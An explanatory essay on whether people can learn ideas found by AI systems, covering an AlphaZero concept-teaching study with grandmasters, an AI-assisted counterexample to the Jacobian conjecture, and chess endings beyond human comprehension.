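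The researchers started with two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart and picked out positions in which the two preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero examines many continuations and chooses one. Its network produces thousands of numbers for every chess position, and the researchers searched for a pattern in these numbers that was stronger along the chosen continuation than along the rejected ones. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.

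Next they discarded candidates that were useless or familiar. To test for usefulness, they took a weaker version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training, which agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of a candidate's positions. They trained it on a few example positions and checked whether it chose better moves in new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they checked whether they could reconstruct each one left more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from those of human grandmasters. This removed 27.1% of those, leaving fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates.

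Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, named them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, with no description in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The published scores are anonymous.

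| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

If the puzzles were independent and equally hard, luck alone would produce a rise this large less than once in 50 attempts. The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

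In one puzzle, a grandmaster brought his bishop out to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to tempt Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The resulting position was the same except that Black's pawn was one square further forward. That weakened the king's defences enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, White would have been lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept beforehand and two of four afterwards. He described an idea of this kind as useful but "not natural".

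When Schut and colleagues taught the weaker network, they also tried random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less than examples of the concept did. They made no similar comparison with the grandmasters, who may simply have learned to expect strange moves. The researchers mention this possibility but think it less likely for players who look for unusual ideas every day.

How the researchers selected concepts matters more for the question of closure. They kept only patterns that a weaker player could learn from a few examples. Many of the patterns they rejected were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but this filter would also have removed anything too difficult to teach this way. The study therefore shows that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge is teachable, but not what share.

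No one can say in words what the grandmasters learned, either. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that such labels oversimplify and that it may not be clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. The grandmasters seem to have picked up a skill from examples, the way children learn grammar, before anyone had written down the rule.

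Nobody knows how many rating points such a concept is worth either. The researchers counted how often players agreed with AlphaZero but did not rate them before and after. In principle, an experimenter could teach the weaker network one concept at a time, have it play a few thousand games after each, and see how much of the 75-point gap each concept closed. This would show how much each idea contributes to the gap, though the contributions would probably not add up to 75 points, because an idea that is worthless alone can be valuable in combination with another.

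### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The AI result that disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 was much easier to understand than to find. According to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), Alpöge's announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the answer. Ramos and colleagues confirmed the result with a proof assistant on the day of the announcement.

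The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which compute a new point from a point's coordinates using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume around each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are very close together always end up in different places. The conjecture said that if a polynomial map's determinant is never zero, no two points end up in the same place, however far apart they start.

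The counterexample sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can add and multiply fractions can check where the points go. For the second point, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

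Tao explained the formula the next day on his blog, *What's new*, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He said it looks like a massive miracle when written out like this. The determinant of such a map could have more than 1,300 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them have to cancel, but a map of this degree has only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find the formula by brute force.

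Mathematicians then found a simple idea behind the counterexample. A cubic expression with roots 1, 2 and 3 can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, because the linear factor can be *x* − 1, *x* − 2 or *x* − 3. So multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one sends three different pairs to the same cubic, just as the counterexample sends three points to one.

The confusion disappears for pairs that are close together. Suppose you know that the linear factor was about *x* − 1, and a slight change to both factors gives a cubic with roots 1.01, 2 and 2.99. The linear factor must now be *x* − 1.01, because the other roots are too far away. Multiplication therefore keeps nearby pairs apart but sends some distant pairs to the same cubic, which are the two properties needed for the counterexample.

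The remaining step is to turn pairs of expressions into points in ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao fixes the scale of the two factors and keeps only the pairs whose product has one chosen coefficient equal to 1. These pairs form a complicated-looking three-dimensional shape inside a five-dimensional space. A polynomial change of coordinates turns this shape into ordinary space and gives the counterexample, apart from trivial changes. Tao could verify this step by calculation, with help from an AI chatbot, but he wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

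So the best-understood of these AI results still contains a step that Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, has checked and can't fully explain. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried to explain the formula another way. They found simple properties that explain which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in it, but they call explaining the coefficients an open problem. Tao's construction does produce the right coefficients, though only through the step he finds miraculous.

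### Hard to find, hard to follow, impossible to follow

An idea is hard to find if people can understand it once they see it but are unlikely to think of it. The counterexample is mostly of this kind, as is AlphaZero's bishop move. A gap made up of such ideas does not stay mysterious for long, because people learn the ideas by studying the machine's results.

An idea is hard to follow if people can understand it only with a lot of time and help. The grandmasters still missed more than half of the puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions, and one called the positions "very complicated". Length alone can make an argument hard to follow. Reading even the 76,000-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis at a line a minute, eight hours a day, would take more than five months. Mathematicians have confirmed that proof, but nobody yet seems to understand it. Many people could divide up such a proof,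 and a machine could look for a shorter one.

Chess endings may offer the nearest thing to an idea that is impossible to follow. Programmers have calculated perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer by starting from all the possible checkmates and working backwards one move at a time. In one of these positions, the stronger side can force mate in 549 moves and no faster, and a computer can confirm that every move is the best. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote of a similar ending, which takes 262 moves, that the moves are beyond comprehension and that a grandmaster would play it no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

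This may not be a limit of human minds. Explaining the 549 moves would mean giving a reason much shorter than the list of moves, such as a plan, and there may be no such reason. The program that calculated the ending has no plan either, since it only looks up each move in a table. If no shorter reason exists, a superintelligence would not understand the ending any better than Krabbé did, and people who know how the table works already understand the ending as well as anyone could.

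None of these cases shows that a machine has an idea that people could never follow. Adults can establish that Nagel's nine-year-olds will never understand Maxwell's equations, because they understand the equations and can see years of patient teaching fail. A machine could do the same for people by teaching one of its ideas to thousands of volunteers for years and setting them new problems along the way. Observers who did not understand the idea could still count the right answers if they could check them, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's moves.

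If the scores never rose above chance, while weaker machines learned the same idea from the same lessons, that would be good but not conclusive evidence of closure, because another teacher might succeed. Schut and colleagues gave the grandmasters a fixed amount of time and did not let them play the positions out against AlphaZero. The grandmasters might have learned the two concepts on which their scores fell if the course had been longer.
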